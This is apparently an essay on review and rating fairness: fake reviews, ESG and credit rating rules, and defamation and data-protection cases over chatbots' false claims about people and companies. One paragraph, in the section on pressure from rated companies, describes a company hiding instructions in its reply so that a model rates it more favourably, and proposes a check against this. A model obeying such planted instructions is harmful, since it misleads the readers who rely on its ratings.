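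In March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, including fake ones that some sellers had just bought. By comparing these sellers with others, He and colleagues estimated that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%. Eight weeks after sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings had dropped from 4.4 to 4.1 and one-star reviews had become more common. This suggests that most of the products were probably poor, rather than good products that needed help getting noticed. A language model that summarizes online reviews of a company will include the fake ones unless someone filters them out.

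Even an honest first review can distort the ones that follow. Park, Shin and Xie (2021), in *The Fateful First Consumer Review*, compared vacuum cleaners sold by both Amazon and Best Buy. More than 30% of them had a positive first review on one site and a negative one on the other. Three years later, these vacuums still had worse ratings and fewer reviews on the site where the first review was negative. A negative first review puts off people who might have bought the product and found that the review was wrong.

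Early praise lasts too, but readers sometimes correct early criticism. For *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik and two co-authors manipulated the ratings of comments on a news site. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. An artificial positive vote made further positive votes 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, while readers tended to offset artificial negative votes. Comments may differ from vacuum cleaners in this way because anyone can read a comment for free and disagree with its rating. A donor who reads that a charity is badly run will probably give elsewhere, and so never learn whether the criticism was fair.

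### What public replies do

Proserpio and Zervas's *Online reputation management* (2017) studied hotels that began replying to reviews. About one in three TripAdvisor reviews gets a response, according to INFORMS's *Want to improve your business's online ratings?*. Hotels tend to start replying after their ratings have dropped, so a later recovery might have happened anyway. Proserpio and Zervas therefore compared ratings on review sites where hotels reply often with ratings on sites where they reply much less. An improvement such as a better breakfast should raise a hotel's ratings on every site, while replies should mainly affect ratings on the sites where guests see them.

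Proserpio and Zervas found that hotel managers' replies to reviews raised ratings by 0.12 stars and the number of reviews by 12%. On a site that rounds to the nearest half star, that would lift a hotel from 4.15, which appears as 4, to 4.27, which appears as 4.5. Negative reviews became rarer but longer. They argue that guests with a weak complaint stay silent if they expect the manager to examine it, while those with a strong one write more.

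A right of reply also keeps some people from posting reviews. Readers lose little if those reviews would have been careless, but a shy guest with a fair complaint may keep quiet too. But a reply leaves the criticism in place and gives readers a second account to compare with it, whereas retaliation and removal on eBay gave future buyers less to read. The subject of an evaluation should therefore be able to answer it and have proven errors corrected, but not punish the evaluator or delete an accurate evaluation.

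In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids clauses in standard contracts that forbid or penalize honest customer reviews. A Federal Trade Commission rule, in force since October 2024, bans buying fake reviews, including those written by AI. It also bans using unfounded legal threats to suppress negative reviews.

### European rules on credit and ESG ratings

Companies have no rights under the GDPR, but EU law gives them some when a credit rating agency rates them. These agencies, such as Moody's, judge how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. The EU's 2009 regulation on them, as amended in 2013, requires an agency to tell a company its rating and the main reasons for it at least one full working day before publication, so that the company can point out factual errors. The agency must also publish its methods and test them against past results.

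When an agency rates a company that didn't ask for a rating, it must state whether the company took part and whether the agency had access to the company's accounts. A company can also claim damages if an agency broke certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence and this affected the rating.

ESG ratings assess a company's environmental, social and governance record, and rating agencies often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) found an average correlation of 0.54 between six agencies' ratings of the same companies. It attributed 56% of the disagreement to agencies measuring the same thing differently, for example by using different indicators of how a company treats its workers. A company can help resolve some of these disagreements because it often knows which figure is right.

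The European Union's 2024 regulation on ESG ratings borrows heavily from the rules for credit ratings. It began to apply on July 2, 2026, according to OneStop ESG's *The EU ESG Rating Regulation Is Now Live* (2026). A rating agency must notify a company during working hours, at least two full working days before it first issues a rating. If the company asks, the agency must show it the data used, including estimates, free of charge.

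The agency must also review its methods at least once a year, publish an outline of them and disclose their limitations, though it can withhold trade secrets. It must make clear that the rating is its own opinion. Companies can complain through a published procedure. According to Arendt's *Regulation on ESG rating providers*, more detailed rules are also in force on what agencies must disclose to the public, their customers and rated companies.

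The regulation does not entitle a company to a better rating. Agencies remain free to choose their methods, and the advance notice is for correcting facts. Agencies have to give this notice only for the first rating, so a mistake in a later update can reach investors before the company learns of it.

### Weaker rights in the United States

American credit rating agencies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must publish their methods and track record and have a procedure for complaints. The law forbids the commission from regulating the substance of ratings and does not require agencies to give companies advance notice of a rating. The international code of conduct for agencies recommends such notice where feasible, and the large agencies generally let companies check a draft for errors.

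Small American firms are more likely to have a commercial credit report than a bond rating. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does not protect these firms, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair practices. In 2021 the commission accused Dun & Bradstreet, the largest supplier of reports on businesses, of giving firms no reliable way to fix errors while selling them a product that was supposed to improve their reports. Under the settlement, the company must investigate disputed information for free or delete it, but a small firm rated by another vendor can't rely on those terms.

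### The risk of pressure from rated companies

Telling a company about a rating in advance also gives it time to lobby, threaten a lawsuit or take its business elsewhere. Credit rating agencies are especially vulnerable to this pressure because the companies they rate usually pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could choose the agency that offered the best rating. Bolton and colleagues mention financial ratings as another field where retaliation could bias evaluations, as it did on eBay.

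The European ESG regulation is meant to limit this pressure. Agencies may not sell consulting services to companies or investors, and analysts may not take part in fee negotiations. An agency may change a rating only in line with its published method. The two-day notice period probably also helps, because it gives a company enough time to find a wrong emissions figure but not to run much of a campaign.

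A company can put pressure on the vendor that runs a language model, though it can't intimidate the model itself, which has no salary to lose. If the vendor puts the company's reply directly into the prompt, the company can also write the reply to sway the model, or hide an instruction in it, as some job applicants might in a résumé. A separate check should compare each claimed correction with a document before the reply reaches the model.

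### How models judge companies

Most research on how language models judge companies concerns investments and brands. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave models arguments for buying and selling particular stocks. When the arguments were balanced, most models preferred large companies. They also tended to keep their first judgment as evidence against it increased, which is worrying for any company that hopes to change a model's assessment by replying to it.

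*Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024) found that models linked global brands with positive qualities and local brands with negative ones, although naming a country in the prompt could make them favor that country's own brands.

Models don't always favor firms from their developer's country. *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Xiang, 2025) found that ChatGPT was more optimistic about Chinese companies than DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was, probably because ChatGPT had less exposure to bad news about them, much of which is in Chinese. A foreign supplier could therefore get too good a rating from a model that has little information about it.

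A model's prior knowledge of a company can interfere with its assessment of a document about that company. Glasserman and Lin (2023) had a GPT model judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a stock. For headlines from the period covered by the model's training data, trades based on its judgments performed better when the researchers removed the company's name, especially for large companies.

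All these studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and a preference among stocks doesn't prove that a current model would misjudge a supplier. An evaluator can test for this by giving the model the same accounts under a famous name and an unknown one. If the ratings differ, hiding the name is an easy improvement, at least when the documents contain the evidence that matters.

### Safeguards for a model's rating of a charity

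Some vendors that use models to rate companies already fall under the European ESG regulation. The definition quoted in Mondaq's *New EU regulation on ESG ratings* covers an opinion or score based on "an established methodology and a defined ranking system of rating categories". A vendor that applies a fixed rubric to thousands of suppliers and sells the scores would probably be covered, but a chatbot's answer to one question about a supplier probably would not, because it has no ranking system. The regulation also excludes private ratings made to order for one customer and, according to EU Monitor, non-commercial ratings by nonprofit organizations.

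Much the same safeguards could work without a legal duty. Suppose a website uses a model to rate 2,000 charities for donors. Before rating a charity, the website could send it the facts it has collected, such as income, spending and number of staff, and ask for corrections. As with simultaneous reviews, the charity couldn't tailor its objections to a score it hadn't seen. Donors would also get a rating based on corrected facts from the start.

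If 10% of the charities sent corrections and each took 20 minutes to check, the work would take about 67 hours. At $60 an hour, that would cost $4,000, or $2 for each charity on the site. The website could then publish the score alongside its rubric, the model's version, the date and the charity's reply. Someone who doesn't sell anything to charities should handle complaints about how the model applied the rubric. The website should refuse requests to delete accurate ratings, and when it corrects a rating, it should add a short note explaining what changed.

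These steps work better for a published rating than for a donor's private question to a chatbot, because the chatbot gives a new answer each time and its answers have no publication date. The steps would also have helped the companies whose Veterans Affairs contracts a model flagged, since a list of the facts it extracted would have shown that it had greatly overestimated the value of some contracts.

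### Organizations with little public record

Small organizations need more protection than the rules for large companies provide, because one hostile review affects their ratings more. A charity with two five-star reviews and a single one-star review averages 3.7 stars, while a charity with 299 five-star reviews and a single one-star review averages 4.99. Similarly, a model that searches the web for a tiny charity might find only the charity's website and one angry post, and give the post far too much weight.

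More evidence helps even when some of it is biased. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, estimate that after 25 transactions, eBay buyers can correctly identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time, despite inflated ratings. A charity's projects vary much more than sales of used phones do, so 25 reports on a charity would probably be less informative. But the comparison supports setting a minimum amount of evidence, as eBay did by hiding detailed averages until a seller had ten ratings.

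Below that minimum, the website should report "not enough information" instead of a low score, and list the documents that would allow a rating. It should also disclose whether the charity took part, as credit rating agencies must for unsolicited ratings. Otherwise donors can't tell a charity that refused to answer from one that never saw the email.

Two working days is too short for a charity with five employees to respond, since one person may handle all the accounts and be on leave. The two weeks that The Unjournal gives authors is more realistic. A small charity also needs its rating to expire, for example when it publishes new accounts, because a bad first rating could drive away the donors it needs to fund the work that would prove the rating wrong.

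## False statements by chatbots about named people and companies

A website that rates charities can send each charity a draft and publish its reply, but a chatbot that answers a homeowner's private question about a solar installer gives the installer no such chance to respond. If the answer is false and the homeowner hires someone else, the installer may never learn why, and the homeowner has no duty to explain. The installer can realistically seek recourse only from the company that operates the chatbot. In the United States, that usually means suing for defamation. Europeans can also use data protection law.

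### The elements of defamation

A defamation plaintiff in the United States must generally prove that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about them, that someone else received it, that the defendant was at fault, and that the plaintiff suffered harm. The details vary by state.

Falsity is often easy to prove against a chatbot, because many of its claims can be checked, such as whether an attorney general sued a company. Operators instead argue that readers shouldn't take any answer as fact because they have been warned about mistakes. AEI, an American think tank, compares this defense to the case of the preacher Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim over an obscene parody in *Hustler* magazine because no reasonable reader would have believed it. The comparison seems weak, because *Hustler*'s readers knew they were reading a joke, while people ask chatbots questions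 to learn the answer.

A chatbot's false statement counts as published once one person other than its subject reads it. People who ask a chatbot about themselves learn what it might tell others, but their own conversation doesn't count as publication. The operator's logs may show who else received the false statement, but the subject normally has to sue to see them.

A private person or company suing for defamation usually has to show negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts look for this knowledge in the employees responsible for the statement, but no employee reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. A public figure's best evidence is therefore often a warning that the company received and ignored. Even then, the company can reply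 that the warning was about an earlier answer and that it didn't know about the later one.

Harm can mean lost contracts or, in some states, emotional distress. Some states presume harm from certain accusations, such as a serious crime.

Section 230, a US federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. It probably doesn't cover claims that a company's own model invented, since nobody else wrote them, but American courts have hardly tested this.

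### Invented facts and harsh opinions

American law mostly protects opinions, unless they imply a false factual claim. "I wouldn't hire this installer" is an opinion, but adding "because the attorney general is suing it" makes a factual claim. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal court held that Google's website rankings were protected opinions. A chatbot's score of 2 out of 10 for the installer would probably be protected too.

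According to a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, Google's AI generated a statement that he posed an unacceptable risk to children because of a "confirmed criminal record" that does not exist. The assessment of risk might be an opinion by itself, but the claim that he has a criminal record is a factual one.

This distinction gives operators an incentive to give scores without reasons. A score alone carries little legal risk, but the reasons for it can include a false statement of fact that the subject could sue over. The subject also needs those reasons to find the mistake.

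### Walters v. OpenAI

The first American case to reach a decision on the evidence came from Georgia. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) recounts that in 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the gun news site AmmoLand, was researching a lawsuit against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT falsely summarized the complaint as a suit against Mark Walters, a radio host, for embezzling money from a gun rights group.

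Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not proved negligence or actual malice, and he had no damages to recover (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Riehl admitted that he hadn't trusted the answer and had quickly found that it was wrong. The ABA Journal reports that, on negligence, the judge cited an expert hired by OpenAI who considered the company the industry's leader in reducing mistakes. She added that Walters could not get punitive damages because he had never requested a correction or retraction.

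The ruling is a poor guide to what happens when the reader is a customer. Riehl was a journalist summarizing a document he could check, but a homeowner comparing installers may move on to the next one without checking what the chatbot said.

### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Starbuck campaigns against corporate diversity programs. In April 2025 he sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 6, 2021, riot at the US Capitol and linked him to the QAnon conspiracy theory. He had complained to Meta in August 2024. According to his lawsuit, Meta responded by blocking his name from written answers, while the chatbot's voice feature kept making false claims. A Meta executive publicly apologized and admitted that the fix had not solved the underlying problem.

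Meta settled in August 2025 without filing a formal response and made Starbuck an adviser on political bias in its AI, according to a New York Times article republished by The Star as *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). Meta would not disclose whether it paid him.

Starbuck sued Google that October for $15 million. He had first complained on the social network X in December 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawyers sent letters to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The lawsuit lists 22 later answers, the first of them two days after the second letter, that accused him of rape, stalking and shooting a man, among other things. Google replied publicly that most of his claims concerned Bard's errors from 2023,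 which it had already addressed, and that a creative user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading.

On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The judge asked only whether Starbuck could possibly win if his account was true. Google had relied on the *Walters* decision, but the judge pointed out that the Georgia court in that case had ruled after seeing evidence about who read the chatbot's answer and which warnings they saw. Delaware law, unlike Georgia's, also doesn't require a plaintiff to prove that a reader actually believed the statement.

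Two of Starbuck's allegations rely on output from Google's AI. He says its output included admissions of giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the bias theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also discusses this attempt to prove malice with a chatbot's output.

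Such admissions are very weak evidence, because a chatbot ordinarily can't look up its operator's usage logs or its developers' motives, and it can invent a precise number just as it can invent a criminal record. The letters to Google's lawyers are much better evidence of what the company knew, although Adams had not seen them and didn't know which falsehoods they mentioned. Starbuck can now demand Google's records, which could show how many people received the answers.

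### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has a stronger claim than Walters or Starbuck because it is probably not a public figure and can point to customers who left. In September 2024 its employees found that AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results, included a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company.

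Wolf River Electric's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), reproduces Google's AI-generated summaries about the company. One summary cited four sources for its account of a lawsuit against Wolf River. An announcement by the attorney general and a local news story, two of the four, covered a real case against other solar companies and did not mention Wolf River. Google's search box also suggested adding "lawsuit" to the company's name. In another summary, the note that generative AI is experimental appeared only after the reader clicked "Show more".

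One customer who had read the summaries canceled a $150,000 contract, even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that they were false. A nonprofit dropped two projects worth about $174,000. The Star reports that the canceled contracts listed in the complaint total $388,000 and that competitors repeated the story to potential customers. Wolf River is seeking at least $110 million, which will be much harder to prove than the individual cancellations.

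Wolf River tried Google's correction tools without success before suing in March 2025. Google said it had acted quickly once it learned of the problem. But in November 2025, 14 months after Wolf River discovered the false claim, a search still returned it, along with advice that customers complain to the attorney general.

A federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that Google had 30 days to move it to federal court and took almost three months. No judge had yet decided whether the summaries were defamatory.

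In another suit over AI Overviews, a man is suing Google in federal court in Illinois over an overview that he says described him as serving a life sentence for multiple murders. Google argued in January 2026 that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, given its disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). If courts generally accept that argument, an operator could avoid liability for almost any falsehood by adding a one-line disclaimer. Wolf River's canceled contracts suggest that some ordinary users do believe the summaries.

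By November 2025, Americans had filed at least six defamation suits over AI output, and none had reached a jury. Nina Brown, a media law professor quoted by The Star, expects companies to settle the cases they might lose. Settlements would help those plaintiffs but would not set a precedent for others.

### An injunction in Munich

German publishers got a court order faster. When people searched for Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, an AI Overview said the company was known for dubious business practices. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that the overview had confused the publishers with other firms. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the publishers sent Google a formal legal warning, but that a search on February 10, 2026, still produced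 a similar answer.

In June the Munich Regional Court held Google directly responsible because the summary was a new answer, not just a set of links to other people's pages. The court ordered Google to stop making the claims or pay a fine. The order is preliminary and covers only these claims. A quick order to stop may help a small company more than damages several years later.

### Accuracy and erasure under the GDPR

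European data protection law gives individuals, though not companies, an easier route than a defamation claim. Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and the organization using it to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. Under Articles 16 and 17, people can demand correction and, in some circumstances, erasure, without having to prove malice, financial loss or that anyone believed the falsehood. Unlike the rights in Article 22, these rights don't depend on an automated decision.

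Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was invented, but the number and sex of his children and his home town were correct. Noyb, an Austrian privacy organization, complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and make it delete the false output and adjust the model. OpenAI answered that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, from before web search was added. Noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer, but argued that the false information might remain in the model.

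Regulators have moved slowly on such complaints. Noyb filed an earlier one in Austria in April 2024, after ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block information about him, which would also have hidden accurate facts. Austria's regulator passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and the Irish regulator was still handling it in March 2025. Noyb directed Holmen's complaint at OpenAI's American company, hoping that Norway's regulator would decide it.

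Italy's regulator acted sooner, temporarily blocking ChatGPT in 2023. In April of that year, it told OpenAI to give people, including those who don't use ChatGPT, a way to have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. In 2024 a task force of the European Data Protection Board said that warnings about mistakes are useful but don't satisfy the duty of accuracy, so the warnings that helped OpenAI in Georgia protect it much less in Europe.

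Regulators disagree about whether these rights apply to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, so people can exercise their rights only over a system's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board concluded later that year that whether a model stores personal data depends on the model. For Holmen, the output matters most, because nobody can read an accusation in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers.

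### Correction forms, disclaimers and name filters

OpenAI says in its European privacy policy that people can report false information about themselves, but that it may not be able to correct it in every case. They can then ask OpenAI to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI asks for the prompts that produced the information, and weighs each request against the public's interest in that information. Google also accepts requests to correct false personal information in Gemini's answers, and has a separate form for legal complaints.

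These forms work best for someone who has a copy of the answer. Holmen could supply one because he had asked the question himself. A person who only hears about an answer from a neighbor may be unable to reproduce it.

A name filter is a crude remedy. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had described as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor it had falsely said was accused of sexual harassment. The filter prevented these falsehoods, but it blocked true information about both men and anyone who shared their names. It also blocked the common name David Mayer, which OpenAI blamed on an error in one of its tools.

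### Why a trained model is hard to correct

A credit bureau can find the row in its database that contains a stranger's conviction and delete it. A language model has no separate record for Holmen to correct, because training adjusts all its weights to predict text well, and each weight affects answers about many subjects. The murders it attributed to him probably weren't stored anywhere either. The model had little information about Holmen, so it produced a plausible story about a Norwegian in the news.

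Researchers can edit some facts that a model has learned. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues treat part of the model as a matrix of weights, W. The matrix turns a list of numbers k, which represents a subject, into another list Wk, which represents what the model associates with it. To make the subject k* produce the new association v*, they replace W with

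W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ,

where u is a list of numbers chosen so that uᵀk* = 1. Multiplying W′ by k* then gives exactly v*. But for any other subject k, the result shifts by (v* − Wk*)(uᵀk). That shift is zero only if uᵀk is zero or the edit changed nothing. Meng and colleagues choose u to keep these side effects small, but they can't remove all of them. Later research found that edited models often failed to update facts that follow from the new one. A model that has learned that a person was never convicted might still answer a question about their time in prison.

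Developers can also train a model further on correct answers, or train it to indicate when it has no information about a person. The correction may fail when someone asks in another language or rephrases the question, and developers have to recheck it whenever they release a new model.

Web search usually helps more, because the model can read current pages and publishers can correct errors on them. But no web page states that Holmen did not kill his sons, so a search helps only if the model doesn't accuse him when it finds no evidence. Wolf River's case shows that a model can also misread what it finds. Before displaying an accusation, the operator could have a second program check that each cited page names the subject and supports the claim. Even a plain text search for "Wolf River" would have eliminated two of the four sources.

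A few clean answers don't prove that a remedy worked. If a chatbot repeats a falsehood in 5% of its answers, someone who asks ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it. A tester would need about 60 answers in a row without the falsehood to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 5%. If 10,000 people ask about the subject in a year, a 5% rate would still mislead 500 of them. The operator can run such tests cheaply, so it should not leave them to the person it has accused.

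### The risk of suppressing true criticism

If removal were easy, a corrupt mayor could use it to hide a real bribery conviction. Operators have little reason to refuse a removal request, because they lose almost nothing by deleting a true accusation and may be sued for keeping a false one. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that liability will make AI search tools stop naming some businesses. This is a trade columnist's forecast, but ChatGPT's name filters show that at least one operator has already chosen to block names instead of correcting false statements.

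Powerful people also get faster attention. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's model Gemma had invented a sexual assault accusation against her, and within days Google withdrew the model from a website where developers could try it. Wolf River, a solar installer, waited more than a year. Starbuck's settlement gave him a role in shaping Meta's AI, which a company like Wolf River could not expect.

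There are good reasons to require people to identify a specific false statement, and to refuse requests to remove a name or all criticism. If a chatbot says someone was sued, the operator can check court records. If a newspaper reports that the mayor took bribes and the mayor denies it, the chatbot should attribute the claim to the newspaper and include the denial, much as a right of reply would. The GDPR limits erasure where freedom of expression requires it, and American defamation law requires public figures to prove actual malice, partly to protect criticism of them.

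The operator should be quicker to remove an accusation if it can find no source for it. Deleting the story about Holmen's sons, for example, does not suppress anyone's criticism, because no person ever made the accusation.
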